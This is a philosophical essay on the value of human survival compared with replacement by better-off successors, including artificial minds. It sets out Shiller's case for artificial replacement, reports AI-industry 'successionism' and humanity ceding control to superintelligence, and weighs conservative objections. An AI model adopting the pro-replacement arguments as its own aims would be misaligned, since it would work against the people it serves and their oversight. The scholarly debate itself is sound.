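# The value of humanity's survival and of possibly better successors under moral uncertainty

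## The choice between human survival and other futures

The ethics of human extinction is a young branch of moral philosophy that studies whether humanity's end would be bad, and why. Much of the writing on it compares a world with people to a world with nobody. A less familiar question is whether it would be better, worse or neither if humans were replaced by other intelligent beings whose lives went better than ours, or who achieved more than we could.

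In the gentlest version of human replacement, people everywhere freely choose, over a few centuries, to have fewer children and eventually none. Nobody kills, sterilises or deceives anybody. As the human population shrinks, beings of another kind settle the places it leaves empty. They live longer than we do, suffer less, and continue mathematics and music at a level no human could reach. The last humans die in old age, in comfort. This scenario lacks most of what makes extinction sound horrific, such as early deaths, fear and the crime of whoever caused it, so an objection to it needs other grounds. Some philosophers don't object. Derek Shiller, for example, argued in 2017 that we should bring about such a replacement.

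The word "successors" covers any non-human intelligent beings who would live after or instead of humans. They might be artificial minds, a newly evolved species, aliens, or our own descendants, changed beyond recognition. Four futures are enough to show the disagreements about them. In the human future, humans go on. In the successor future, fewer beings replace us, and each has a better life than ours. In the crowded future, a vast number of successors have lives barely worth living. In the empty future, nobody follows us. Hardly anyone hopes for the crowded future, but it is included because a huge number of barely good lives might add up to more good than a smaller number of excellent ones, and people who agree about nearly everything else disagree about whether that would make it the better future.

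For most of Western history, almost nobody thought human extinction possible. The philosopher Émile P. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, attributes this to Christian belief and to the idea of a "Great Chain of Being" from which no link could go missing, an idea that Georges Cuvier and others refuted in the early 1800s. Detailed argument about the value of our survival is mostly recent. Bennett (1978), in *On maximizing happiness*, held that only the welfare of actual people, present and future, counts, so the happiness of merely possible people is no reason to create them. He still wanted humanity to continue. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, quotes his reason, that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", with long endeavours still incomplete, and adds that Bennett considered this only a personal preference. In the closing pages of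 *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gave two grounds for thinking the destruction of mankind uniquely bad: the happiness it would prevent, and the loss of future achievements in science, art and moral progress. Neither ground is specific to *Homo sapiens*, so a reader could accept both without objecting to happy and accomplished successors. The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed such successors. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, quotes his forecast in *Mind Children* that the human race would be "swept away by the tide of cultural change" and usurped by its artificial progeny. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1994 that robots would inherit the Earth and would be our children.

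### Dying out and being gone

Two people may agree that it would be bad if a pandemic ended the human race, but Torres points out that their reasons may differ. One may be thinking of Going Extinct, the event itself, in which some eight billion people suffer and die early. The other may also be thinking of Being Extinct, the condition that follows, in which all the people who could have lived never do. Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could live on this planet if humanity lasted another ten million years.

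Parfit's best-known example separates the harm of the deaths from the loss of the future. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because survivors of the first could rebuild and go on to have a long history. Someone who cares only about the deaths themselves will say that the last 1% are as bad as any other 1%, and that extinction adds no further harm.

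Gentle replacement takes away nearly all the badness of the event, though perhaps not quite all. Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what we value in our own lives depends on our confidence that others will come after us, and that people who expected imminent extinction would grow despondent and detached. It is hard to say how far this applies to a last human generation who knew that nonhuman successors would take up their work.

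Human extinction could leave a planet with no successors or one where successors flourish, so Torres distinguishes two kinds of extinction. Terminal extinction occurs when *Homo sapiens* dies out for ever, whether or not it leaves successors. Final extinction occurs when it dies out for ever and leaves none. The empty future involves both, the successor and crowded futures involve only terminal extinction, and the human future involves neither. Torres adds a third term, normative extinction, for the case where successors exist but lack something they ought to have. The example is a population of machines that hold conversations and do experiments but have no conscious experience. Anyone who thinks that nothing has value without consciousness will rank a planet full of such machines no higher than an empty one.

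The word "humanity" can easily obscure these distinctions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as Earth-originating intelligent life, and Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice*, would extend it to any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. Under such broad definitions, the disappearance of our species might not count as human extinction. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, calls this a linguistic trick by which people who would be content to see *Homo sapiens* disappear can present themselves as opponents of extinction.

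Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers tend to build into the definition whatever they value about human beings. She asks the reader to imagine a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason. The species survives, but language, science and art are gone, and many people would say that humanity had ended. Her definition requires human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so for her a takeover by uploaded or artificial minds would end humanity however well those minds did. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) similarly observes that someone who wants to conserve what already exists will count as human only beings who resemble us in mind and body, while someone who cares most about which values govern the future may accept very alien descendants, provided they became alien for good reasons.

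Torres is right about the practical danger, though. Two people can both say they oppose human extinction while one hopes to preserve the species and the other hopes it is replaced. It is safer to use "human" to mean *Homo sapiens* and to argue separately about what is valuable.

### Three families of view

Torres sorts opinions about extinction into three families. Holders of equivalence views think that extinction is exactly as bad as the process of dying out, so it is terrible if it involves mass death but not bad at all if everyone simply decides against having children. Holders of further-loss views also count the loss of things such as the happiness, knowledge or art that would otherwise have existed. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who held a view of this kind, saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy in an individual but thought a universal refusal to have children would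 be the greatest crime conceivable. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity ceased to exist, usually because human life contains so much suffering or because humans do so much damage to other living things. Most of them reject killing as a means. David Benatar, for example, argues that coming into existence is always a harm and wants people to stop having children.

Torres's scheme works well for a choice between the human future and the empty one. It works less well once successors come in.

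The choice is simplest for an equivalence theorist. She sees nothing bad in the handover if nobody suffers, and the same goes for a voluntary slide into the empty future. As far as extinction is concerned, she may have no preference among the four futures.

Further-loss theorists disagree about what the loss is, and so about whether successors could make up for it. If the loss that troubles them is happiness or the unfinished work of science, successors can make up for it and might more than do so, in which case such a theorist could rank the successor future above the human one. If the loss is of something specifically human, such as the ways of life people are attached to now, successors can't replace it, however many or gifted they are, and the successor future shares this defect with the empty one.

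Torres counts supporters of replacement in the third family, the pro-extinctionists, because the species would probably not survive in a world its successors ran. This is fair as a statement about terminal extinction, but it groups together people who would place the same future at opposite ends of their rankings. Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more conscious life of any kind, so he would welcome an empty future and regret one with successors. Someone who wants better-off successors to take over would welcome the successor future, and usually regards final extinction as the worst thing that could happen. Many supporters of replacement are further-loss theorists who think humans aren't needed to produce or enjoy the goods at stake.

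### The terms of the comparison

Ranking the four futures requires an axiology, a theory of which states of affairs are better than others. This is distinct from a theory of what one must do, since a person might think the successor future better than the human one and still hold that nobody has the right to impose it. Mogensen assumes only that facts about what is better have some bearing on what we ought to do, alongside other considerations. He compares whole histories that share the same past and differ in what comes next, so he isn't asking whether human history has been worthwhile so far.

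Much of the disagreement concerns lifetime welfare, which is how well a whole life goes for the one who lives it. A life is worth living if its lifetime welfare is above zero. On the total view, the value of a world is the sum of the lifetime welfare in it. The empty future is then worse than the human one if the lives ahead are good on balance, and the crowded future could be the best of all if it were crowded enough. On the average view, the value of a world is the average lifetime welfare in it. This favours the successor future, where lives go best, and not the crowded one. On a person-affecting view, the only people whose welfare matters are those who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. The successors in the gentle story are in neither group, because they will exist only if we make way for them, so their happiness is no reason to make way.

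The philosopher Owen Clifton objects to the total view in an abstract on a Queen's University page. Losing a utopian future seems terrible, while losing a dystopian one does not. Yet a large enough dystopia might contain more total happiness than a utopia, in which case the total view would count its loss as worse.

Welfare may not be the only thing that matters. Something has final value, often called intrinsic value, if it is valuable for its own sake and not for what it brings about. According to Finneron-Burns, Johann Frick ascribes final value to humanity, citing our capacities for language and rational thought, our response to moral reasons, and our art and sense of history. If he is right, something of value could be lost in the successor future even if everyone in it were better off than we are. How much would be lost depends on whether the value lies in those capacities, which successors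 might share, or in the human species itself.

The choice also depends on which beings have moral status, meaning that they or their interests matter morally in their own right. Many philosophers think moral status requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Some think consciousness without such feelings might be enough, and others would include a creature that had preferences but no experiences. Philosophers also disagree about whether a mouse's pain counts as much as an equally intense human pain, or whether some beings have a higher status than others. Such a hierarchy could put successors above us, below us or level with us.

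Mogensen argues that the value of humanity's future includes what happens to every being with moral status who lives in it. He observes that our abysmal treatment of animals is a bad sign for any artificial minds we might come to regard as tools. A future in which humans survive could therefore go very badly for most of the other beings in it.

### Doubt about facts and doubt about values

Nobody knows how any of these futures would turn out. In his later work Parfit wrote that our descendants *might* make the future very good, and Mogensen remarks that "might" falls far short of "will". Successors could be cruel or miserable, or fail to last. These doubts are about the facts, and in the simplest case we can assign each possible outcome a probability, settle how good it would be, and compare the prospects. Philosophers disagree, though, about how much weight to give to small chances and to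 risk.

Suppose we knew exactly how many successors there would be, how long they would last and how good each of their lives would be. We could still be unsure whether the total view or a person-affecting view was correct, and so whether those lives gave us any reason to make room for them. Moral uncertainty is this kind of doubt, about which moral theory is true rather than about the facts.

Doubts about facts and doubts about values often arise together. An artificial successor might, for example, pursue goals and protest when someone thwarts it. Whether it feels anything is a very hard factual question. Even if it felt nothing, thwarting it might still matter morally, and examining how the machine works won't settle that question of value.

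Mogensen thinks an assessment of the future should take both into account. Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden have argued that moral uncertainty makes no real difference to what we ought to choose. If they are right, a person deciding whether to make way for successors ought to follow the true moral theory, however little confidence she has in it.

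## The view that better-off successors should replace us

The most direct argument for letting other beings replace us is in Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). Shiller argues that once we can design artificial creatures who have significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should bring about our own extinction and devote the planet's resources to them. He calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis. It rests on two assumptions about technology and one moral principle, and he thinks many people already accept a similar principle.

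### Shiller's premises

His first assumption is that we will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose. He lists consciousness, happiness and unhappiness, close relationships, creativity, free will (in whatever sense humans have it) and religious or artistic insight. He admits that machine consciousness is the most controversial of these, and he defends it only in a footnote. He argues there that engineers are copying more and more of what neurons do, so a machine built from the right artificial neurons should one day act just as we do. He thinks we would then be under considerable pressure to believe that it had experiences too.

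The second assumption is that we needn't pass on our vices. Evolution shaped human bodies for survival rather than well-being, which is why we ache, decline, want things we can't have and treat each other badly. A designer would have no reason to copy any of this. Shiller expects it to be comparatively easy to make creatures who are kind, wise, emotionally stable and permanently healthy.

The moral part of Shiller's argument begins with a claim few people would deny, that it is wrong to enrich ourselves by burning fuel that will make the Earth far worse to live on in 2200. Energy policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations each policy produces a different set of people. The people who suffer the heat can't complain that a cleaner policy would have been better for them, because they would never have existed under it. Philosophers call this the nonidentity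 problem. Shiller thinks burning the fuel is still wrong, and he gives the reason as the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, which says that we should not improve our own well-being by harming future generations far more than we benefit, even if our choice affects who those generations will be. The positive version, the Future Beneficence Principle, says that we should make a fairly small sacrifice if it would make future generations much better off, again even if our choice affects who they will be.

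Shiller argues that someone who accepts the first principle should accept the second, because nobody can draw a good line between them. He doubts that it matters in itself whether we *do* something to the future, by spoiling it, or merely *allow* something, by failing to improve it. He suspects that this distinction gets its appeal from the one between intending a bad result and foreseeing it, and neither principle mentions intentions. Nor does it help to say that lowering people's well-being is worse than failing to raise it, because neither policy lowers the well-being of any particular future person. Each brings different people into existence. A rule against lowering well-being could then only forbid choosing the less happy population over the happier one, so it already favours the happier one.

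One could hold that we must not make the future worse than it would otherwise have been, but need not make it better. Shiller replies that when the future depends so heavily on our decision, there may be no such baseline for comparison.

He adds an argument from side effects. Almost every large policy leaves some future people badly off. If we had special reasons to avoid harming them and no reasons of similar weight to benefit anyone, we could hardly adopt any policy, even one whose good effects far outweigh the bad.

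Shiller also draws on the principle of procreative beneficence, which the bioethicist Julian Savulescu proposed in 2001. It says that prospective parents should select, from the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. Savulescu was writing about medical choices in ordinary reproduction, but Shiller extends the principle to artificial children. If an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, the principle seems to favour the artificial child, and he considers it morally irrelevant that the child is made of silicon. He adds his own principle because Savulescu's concerns only the next generation, whereas a lasting utopia would also benefit every generation after that.

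Shiller's conclusion is milder than his paper's title suggests. He claims that replacement would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but he doesn't say that refusing would be wrong, and he allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave the final choice with each of us. He rules out forcing replacement on people who don't want it, and he asks nobody to commit suicide. Artificial beings could take over as one generation succeeds another, or each human generation could be much smaller than the last. The last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. In one respect he goes further than the title, because in a footnote he describes as "about as plausible" the thesis that we should also replace all animal life on Earth, since wild animals suffer so much.

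### Three objections and his replies

One objection to replacing us is that imperfection may make our lives better. People who could get whatever they wanted might be happy but shallow, and achievement may require a real chance of failure. Shiller grants much of this. But it would be remarkable luck if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of misery, and we don't act as if it had. For example, parents don't teach their children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more later. If some hardship does improve a life, designers could include it by making successors who die, gamble, or look for love and usually fail to find it.

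A second objection is that we could improve human beings instead. Shiller replies that building new beings from scratch will probably be easier, because our bodies didn't evolve to be easy to repair and our traits come from complex interactions between genes and environment. He adds that even perfected humans would need farmland, space and belongings, which artificial beings might do without. The first part of this reply is a forecast that could prove wrong. The second would hold however far medicine advanced, but it changes the argument. If enhanced humans lived just as well as artificial beings, the objection to them would be that they needed more resources. That is a reason to replace them only if we add that it is good to fit more lives into the same resources, or that the rest of nature would benefit from the room.

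The third objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that designers could produce creatures far more varied than humans, who share one basic physiology and psychology, and that humans have destroyed much of the world's natural diversity. Shiller also suggests that it may be unfair to create worse-off beings for the sake of variety. If the species does have value of this kind, Shiller argues, a token number of humans in small communities would preserve it.

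In that last answer, he concedes more than he seems to notice. A few thousand humans would use a negligible share of the Earth's resources, so removing them would free almost nothing for anyone else. The argument from resources therefore supports a very large reduction in the human population, but gives hardly any support to the extinction that the thesis recommends.

### From avoiding harm to giving benefits

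Shiller says that sceptics may read his paper as a *reductio*, showing that one of the premises must be false because together they lead to an unacceptable conclusion. He suggests three ways to resist the argument: denying that we could create artificial minds or know that we had done so, claiming that something in us is irreplaceable, or holding that we owe future generations little. He considers the last of these extreme. A less extreme response is to accept the duty not to harm future generations but question whether a duty to benefit them follows.

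It does follow if we explain the climate case in Shiller's way, by comparing populations. On that explanation, choosing the polluted future is wrong because its people are worse off than the people who could have lived instead. Ordinary humans would likewise be worse off than their possible successors. But perhaps the choice is wrong because we shouldn't subject anyone to drought and disease, whoever they turn out to be, and people who suffer them have a grievance even if their lives are worth living. A future of ordinary human lives need not leave anyone with that grievance, and the happier beings we never made don't exist to have one. On this account, the Future Nonmaleficence Principle can be true and the Future Beneficence Principle false.

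Shiller could still argue that every policy has side effects that leave somebody with a grievance, so we could never act unless benefits counted for something. That seems right, but benefits might count only by making up for harms. The joys in a child's life help to justify having her even though she will sometimes be ill and unhappy, but few people infer that every couple has a duty to have children for the sake of those joys. Benefits need less weight to excuse the bad effects of a good policy than to call for the creation of a new kind of being. Shiller's argument therefore doesn't establish a duty to create successors. He may not need one, since he claims only that replacement would be good and decent, so an opponent has to show that the successors' better lives give us no reason at all to create them.

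Shiller's principle applies only where we would lose comparatively little, but this condition is also looser than it looks, because he doesn't say which gain we should compare our loss with. He thinks replacement would not harm us too much. Yet many people would regard having no grandchildren, or belonging to the last human generation, as one of the greatest losses they could suffer. That loss might be decisive when compared with the gain to the next generation, but almost any sacrifice by people now alive will look small compared with the gain to every generation of a perpetual utopia.

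The philosopher John Danaher gives one reason to think the loss might be smaller than people expect. He takes up Scheffler's idea that our lives draw meaning from the human-like lives that will continue after our deaths, and argues that artificial offspring could supply those lives, perhaps better than biological offspring can. This is a reason to make artificial offspring for our own sake, but not to stop having biological offspring.

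The parallel with Savulescu has a weak point too. His principle ranks the children a couple could have, and opponents of replacement dispute whether an artificial being counts as one of them. Parents who choose between two embryos have a child of their own either way. Shiller may be right that being made of silicon makes no difference, but a principle about choosing among one's own children can't establish that.

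### One better life for each human life

Many people suspect that arguments for replacement depend on the total view and can be avoided by rejecting it. *Eigenism* (2026) blames "the logic of utilitarianism" for the idea that we should give way to digital minds because the resources that keep one human alive could support many of them. It compares a billion joyful humans with a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. It responds that well-being has moral weight only when it is suitably connected to what already exists, and that a vast number of near-identical minds must divide the value of whatever they have in common.

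The simplest case for replacement compares populations of the same size. Suppose one future contains ten billion humans, each with a lifetime welfare of 50, and another contains ten billion successors, each with a welfare of 80. The future with successors is better on the total view, the average view, and a critical-level view, on which an added life improves the world only by the amount its welfare exceeds a fixed level, say 20. Because the populations are the same size, this conclusion requires only the judgement that it is better for the lives that are lived to be better ones. People who find the crowded future repellent usually accept that judgement, and it is often why they find that future repellent.

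Rejecting the total view can even make replacement easier to defend. Suppose only four billion successors could live in our place, each still at a welfare level of 80. Total welfare would fall from 500 billion to 320 billion, so replacement would be worse on the total view but still better on the average view.

A different kind of claim does block replacement at equal numbers. On a person-affecting view, the switch is better for none of the future humans or successors, because whether they exist depends on our choice. The case for replacement also fails if we may favour our own kind, or if humanity is worth keeping for its own sake even when something better could take its place. *Eigenism*'s argument about near-identical minds doesn't apply to ten billion distinct individuals, but its argument about connection to what already exists does. That argument is closer to these last two claims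 than to an objection to counting welfare.

### Successors as insurance

A more cautious proposal is to make successors only if humans are doomed. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should try to preserve them. They don't base this on the benefits of being alive, and they report Murphy's objection to doing so. If we ought to continue the species because life benefits those who live it, then our descendants ought to stop being human if that would benefit them more.

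Lavazza and Vilaça imagine irreversible climate change or an incurable virus, unfolding slowly enough for people to prepare. Engineers would build humanoid robots that learn by imitation to speak, judge and behave like particular people or like a typical person. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that we could make billions of these robots, so someone would have to decide whom to copy and which traits to leave out. They propose giving this decision to a machine-learning system trained on human accomplishments and aimed at flourishing, because they think democratic procedures could hardly settle it. Such a system might apply a standard more consistently than a parliament would, but people would have to decide what counts as flourishing before training it.

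These robots would probably not be conscious, and Lavazza and Vilaça accept that much of what is valuable about humans would then be lost. They think some of it would remain, because the robots could act morally, advance knowledge and perhaps restart sentient life from its chemical components.

Lavazza and Vilaça's plan needs a much weaker premise than Shiller's. Shiller's successors have to be better off than we would have been, while theirs only have to be better than an empty future. Even an opponent of replacement can accept that premise. *Why I am not a successionist* supports trying to build a worthy AI successor if human extinction is nearly inevitable, but rejects choosing one because it would be "better".

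Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, calls the proposal a form of insurance and worries that it accepts extinction too soon. The money and talent needed to prepare successors might do more good if we spent them on keeping humans alive, including by making AI safe. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors might hold off a rogue superintelligence. Erler replies that we would expect friendly machines capable of that to be able to save us too. But he thinks it fair to respond that refusing to plan for the worst case would be irresponsible, since we can't be certain of avoiding it.

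His worry is more serious the less value the successors would preserve and the more danger the preparations would add. Suppose an empty future has zero value and humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction. If successors were certain to follow us and would preserve half the value of a human future, preparing them would be worthwhile unless the diverted effort pushed the risk above 20%. If they would preserve only a tenth, a rise to just over 11% would cancel the benefit. Erler doubts that successors without consciousness would have much value, and if he is right, preparing them is worthwhile only if it adds very little risk.

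Lavazza and Vilaça answered him in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024). They still think the successors are worth creating, but not in order to hasten our end on the grounds that we are imperfect. Replying to another critic, Walter Glannon, they stressed that their scenario is an Earth that has become completely uninhabitable for beings like us. That makes the choice easy in principle, but the robots would have to be under development well before anyone could be sure that the Earth would become uninhabitable.

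### Who defends replacement now

Support for replacement now extends beyond academic philosophy. Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) describes an invitation-only symposium held in New York in September 2025 about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. The organiser, the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella, compared humanity to a torch carrying the flame of consciousness and asked whether we were its best carrier. Samuel also mentions Google co-founder Larry Page, who in 2015 accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. Another of her examples is Guillaume Verdon, whose movement for developing AI as fast as possible has, in his words, "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

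Samuel considers the view highly influential, while the critical essay *Alignment and succession* describes its supporters as few but growing in influence. Neither gives a count. The essay credits the name "successionism" to the AI researcher Andrew Critch. It also distinguishes humanity's giving up control of the future from its disappearing as the beings whose experiences matter. This distinction is useful because many people in AI expect humanity to lose control but don't want it to disappear. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI lab who sees no alternative to rule by a superintelligence but says it isn't the outcome he prefers.

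Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), goes further. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that succession to AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable. He argued that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He added that we could regard these beings as our offspring and be proud of them, and that any change should be voluntary. Even if all four claims are correct, they support only a prediction of succession and can't show that it would be good. Patel pointed out that kinship doesn't settle this either, since the Nazis were human and we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis.

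Others have different reasons. The cosmologist Martin Rees seems to make our replacement depend on whether the machines are conscious, judging from the title Faggella gave their interview, "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". In *After The Humans Are Gone*, the philosopher Eric Dietrich argues that the best thing for humans and the rest of life on Earth would be for us to build intelligent machines and then bring about our own extinction. In October 2026 Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer and then hands over to the main system. According to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace us, though Musk didn't say in the post what would happen to humans afterwards.

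In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres objects that the label "AI successionism" leaves out many influential technologists. They reject separate AI successors and want to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres still counts them as pro-extinctionists.

Samuel's own objection is that value is always value *to* someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. This is a good reply to people who speak of the universe's drive towards intelligence, since it is hard to see who would benefit from fulfilling that drive. It is less effective against Shiller, because the successors he describes would fall in love and enjoy their lives, so their future would be good for them.

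## The view that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake

Someone can believe everything Shiller says about how well his successors would live and still want humanity to continue. Few of us would let a museum scrape the paint off a masterpiece to reuse the canvas for a slightly better picture. In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a general bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. Cohen was a Marxist, and this conservatism about value has little to do with party politics.

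### Valuing the thing as well as its value

Cohen argued against the idea that a painting or a person matters only for the value it contains, which would mean that we should exchange it for anything containing more. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes Cohen's complaint that someone who happily swaps a fine statue for a somewhat better one treats the first as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value".

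Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the principle with Michelangelo. Suppose he carved his *David* from a unique material and later realised that he could have made an even more beautiful *Eve* from it. He could now make *Eve* only by destroying *David*. On Cohen's view, we should keep *David* even though everyone agrees that *Eve* would be better.

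Cohen distinguished two ways of valuing something beyond the value it contains. In particular valuing, we value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, as people with no connection to *David* can value it. In personal valuing, we value a thing because of its relation to us. A bride may keep her wedding dress when she could have a finer one, and a musician may keep the battered instrument she learned on. Cohen also touched on the idea that we should accept some things as given and not shape everything to our purposes.

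He applied both kinds of valuing to human beings. Asked to imagine a genetic change that would rid us of envy, he said he wouldn't want to remove all our bad features, because they are part of what makes humans the particular creatures we cherish. Pugh and colleagues report that he thought we had one reason to preserve human beings because of the kind of value they have, and another because "they are us". The first reason should carry weight with anyone, but the second is a form of attachment to our own kind that an alien would not share.

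Nebel doubts that Cohen has justified the principle. He agrees that we shouldn't care about a valuable thing merely as a container of value, but denies that this obliges us to keep it. For example, nobody has reason to preserve a sandcastle forever, and you should exchange a pleasant sensation for a slightly more pleasant one if you can, even though the first is good in itself. Nebel's own version of conservatism applies to valuable beings for whom things can go well or badly, and it rests on our reasons to care about their good. It would protect living people from replacement, but would protect humanity as a whole only if things can go well or badly for humanity in a way that isn't just a matter of how its members fare.

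### Frick's argument

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) compares two reasons for wanting humanity to last. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives ever lived. The other, which he favours, is that humanity has final value and that sustaining it is the fitting response. He groups humanity with natural wonders, great works of art and cultures, and argues that someone who recognises the value of such a thing will care whether it continues to exist.

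Suppose eight trillion people could live all at once, after which humanity would die out, or the same number could live as a thousand successive populations of eight billion. If all the lives were equally good, total welfare would be the same either way, so anyone who cared only about the total would have no preference. Most people would prefer the long history, and Frick's view can explain why. We can want humanity to last without wanting it to be as large as possible, just as a person who loves the Great Sphinx wants it to last but doesn't want a second one. Frick could hardly have appealed to the value of the extra lives, since he also defends the principle of neutrality, which holds that adding a life worth living makes a world neither better nor worse.

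The same reasoning counts against replacement. The vast numbers in the crowded future give us no reason to bring it about. The beings in the successor future may each have better lives than we do, but that alone doesn't justify giving up humanity for them, any more than the beauty of *Eve* justifies destroying *David*.

Unlike a statue such as the Sphinx, which will last if people leave it alone, humanity needs new people because everyone now alive will die. Finneron-Burns therefore compares it to a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old. She finds it unclear how many people conserving humanity would require. A man and a woman who could feed themselves and have children but never rebuild the population would keep the species alive for a while without reassuring anyone worried about extinction. Frick wants humanity to flourish and not just "grimly soldier on", so he would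 presumably require enough people to sustain the arts and sciences.

To object to a gentle handover to successors, a conservative must treat humanity itself as the valuable particular, something that lasts while its members come and go. The objection can't rest on conserving the people who exist today, since they will die either way. It also can't rest on conserving the particular humans who would have been born later. Cohen did extend his protection to future things, but Bader (2013), in a review of Cohen's collection *Finding Oneself in the Other*, explains that it covers only things that will exist whichever option we choose, and those humans won't exist if we make way for successors.

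Mogensen holds that conservatism can bear on which futures are better, as well as on how to treat valuable things, because we can rank whole histories in a way that gives weight to how long valuable things last. A conservative can therefore call the successor future worse than the human one, even if it came about by accident and nobody did anything wrong.

### Whether humanity deserves to be conserved

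Mogensen stresses that Cohen's conservative bias covers only what is valuable on the whole, and that Cohen excluded unjust social arrangements even when they have some value. Humans are capable of art and science, but also of great evil and of indifference to it. If our survival would lead to so much suffering that the total view favoured extinction, Mogensen would take this as strong evidence that humanity lacks the overall value Cohen had in mind. A conservative then couldn't appeal to humanity's final value to outweigh the suffering.

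This inference seems hasty when the suffering is a misfortune. People in a famine don't become less worth preserving because their lives are going badly. The inference is stronger when humans cause the suffering, as they do with animals, because the harm is then evidence about humanity itself.

Robert Nozick wrote in 1989 that humanity had lost its worthy status by committing the Holocaust, so it "now would not be a special tragedy if humankind ended". Mogensen admits that the exact meaning is unclear, but suggests that Nozick was denying that we should value humanity as a conservative might value the Grand Canyon or the paintings of Fra Angelico.

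An obvious reply is that particular people committed the Holocaust, not the species, and that it would be perverse to blame all of humanity when that includes the victims. But this reply also makes it harder to praise humanity for its achievements, since most of us had no more part in writing Bach's cantatas than in running the camps. If humanity as a whole can take credit for the music, it is hard to see why it shouldn't also take blame for the murders.

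Frick could answer that he values our capacities and isn't judging our record, since people who ignore moral reasons still have the capacity to respond to them. But we also have a capacity for cruelty, and a fair appraisal has to include it. Kahane, Pugh and Savulescu (2016), in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, find it plausible that the good humanity has produced outweighs the evil. They offer no tally, and it would be hard to construct one. Still, even if humans did something unforgivable, Nozick's conclusion follows only if no amount of good could restore the species' standing, and he gives us little reason to believe that.

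Conservatism also supports an objection to humanity, because if species and ecosystems have final value, a conservative should want to keep them too, and humans are destroying them. Mogensen reports that over the past five hundred years, extinction rates among mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have been at least as high as those that produced the five great mass extinctions. Losses on a comparable scale could follow within as little as three hundred years. New species do arise after mass extinctions, and today's tropical rainforests arose as a result of the asteroid impact that triggered the most recent one. But this is little comfort to a conservative, who wants to keep the particular things that exist. For the same reason, she isn't satisfied by Shiller's suggestion that designers could make creatures more varied than humans.

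The charge gives conservatives a strong reason to change how humans live. It supports human extinction only if humans can't or won't stop destroying other species, and if what they would destroy matters more than humanity does. Nor does it automatically support creating successors, who might need the land and minerals as much as we do. Mogensen concludes that philosophers have overstated the conservative case for human survival. That seems right if those philosophers meant to show that our survival is good however we behave. But the case still gives us a reason to prefer reforming humanity to replacing it.

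### A price or a prohibition

If humanity does deserve conservation, we still need to know how much better successors would have to be before we should make way for them. Cohen gave no general answer. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes him asking readers not to expect one. Cohen did hold that justice always outweighs the conservative bias, and that even a justified replacement calls for some regret.

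According to Bader's formula for the bias, we should replace an existing thing only if *y* − *x* > Δ(*x*), where *x* is the thing's value, *y* is the value of its replacement, and Δ(*x*) is the additional protection the existing thing enjoys. If humanity is worth 100 and its protection is worth 30, we should refuse successors worth 120 and accept successors worth 140. The formula assumes that we can measure humanity's final value and the successors' welfare on one scale, which many philosophers would dispute.

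The value of preserving humanity for its own sake weighs more heavily against Shiller's argument if we count it in every generation rather than once. Shiller expects successors to do better than humans in each generation. Suppose they do better by 20 units each time. If preserving humanity is worth 30 units, counted once, replacement becomes worthwhile after two generations. But if humanity's survival through each further generation is worth another 30, replacement never becomes worthwhile. Mogensen's suggestion that a history is better the longer its valuable things last fits the second way of counting, though it leaves open how much value each generation should add.

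Bader finds a deeper problem in treating the bias as additional value. Once successors exist, they are valuable existing things too, so they should also be protected. Before the handover, humanity is worth 130, including its protection, and the successors are worth 120, so we refuse to be replaced. Afterwards the successors, now protected too, are worth 150, and it seems we should be glad somebody overruled us. Suppose also that we could have chosen successors worth 140 instead. They were good enough to replace humanity, but they aren't good enough to replace the successors we now have, so choosing the successors worth 120 was a mistake at the time but no longer needs correcting.

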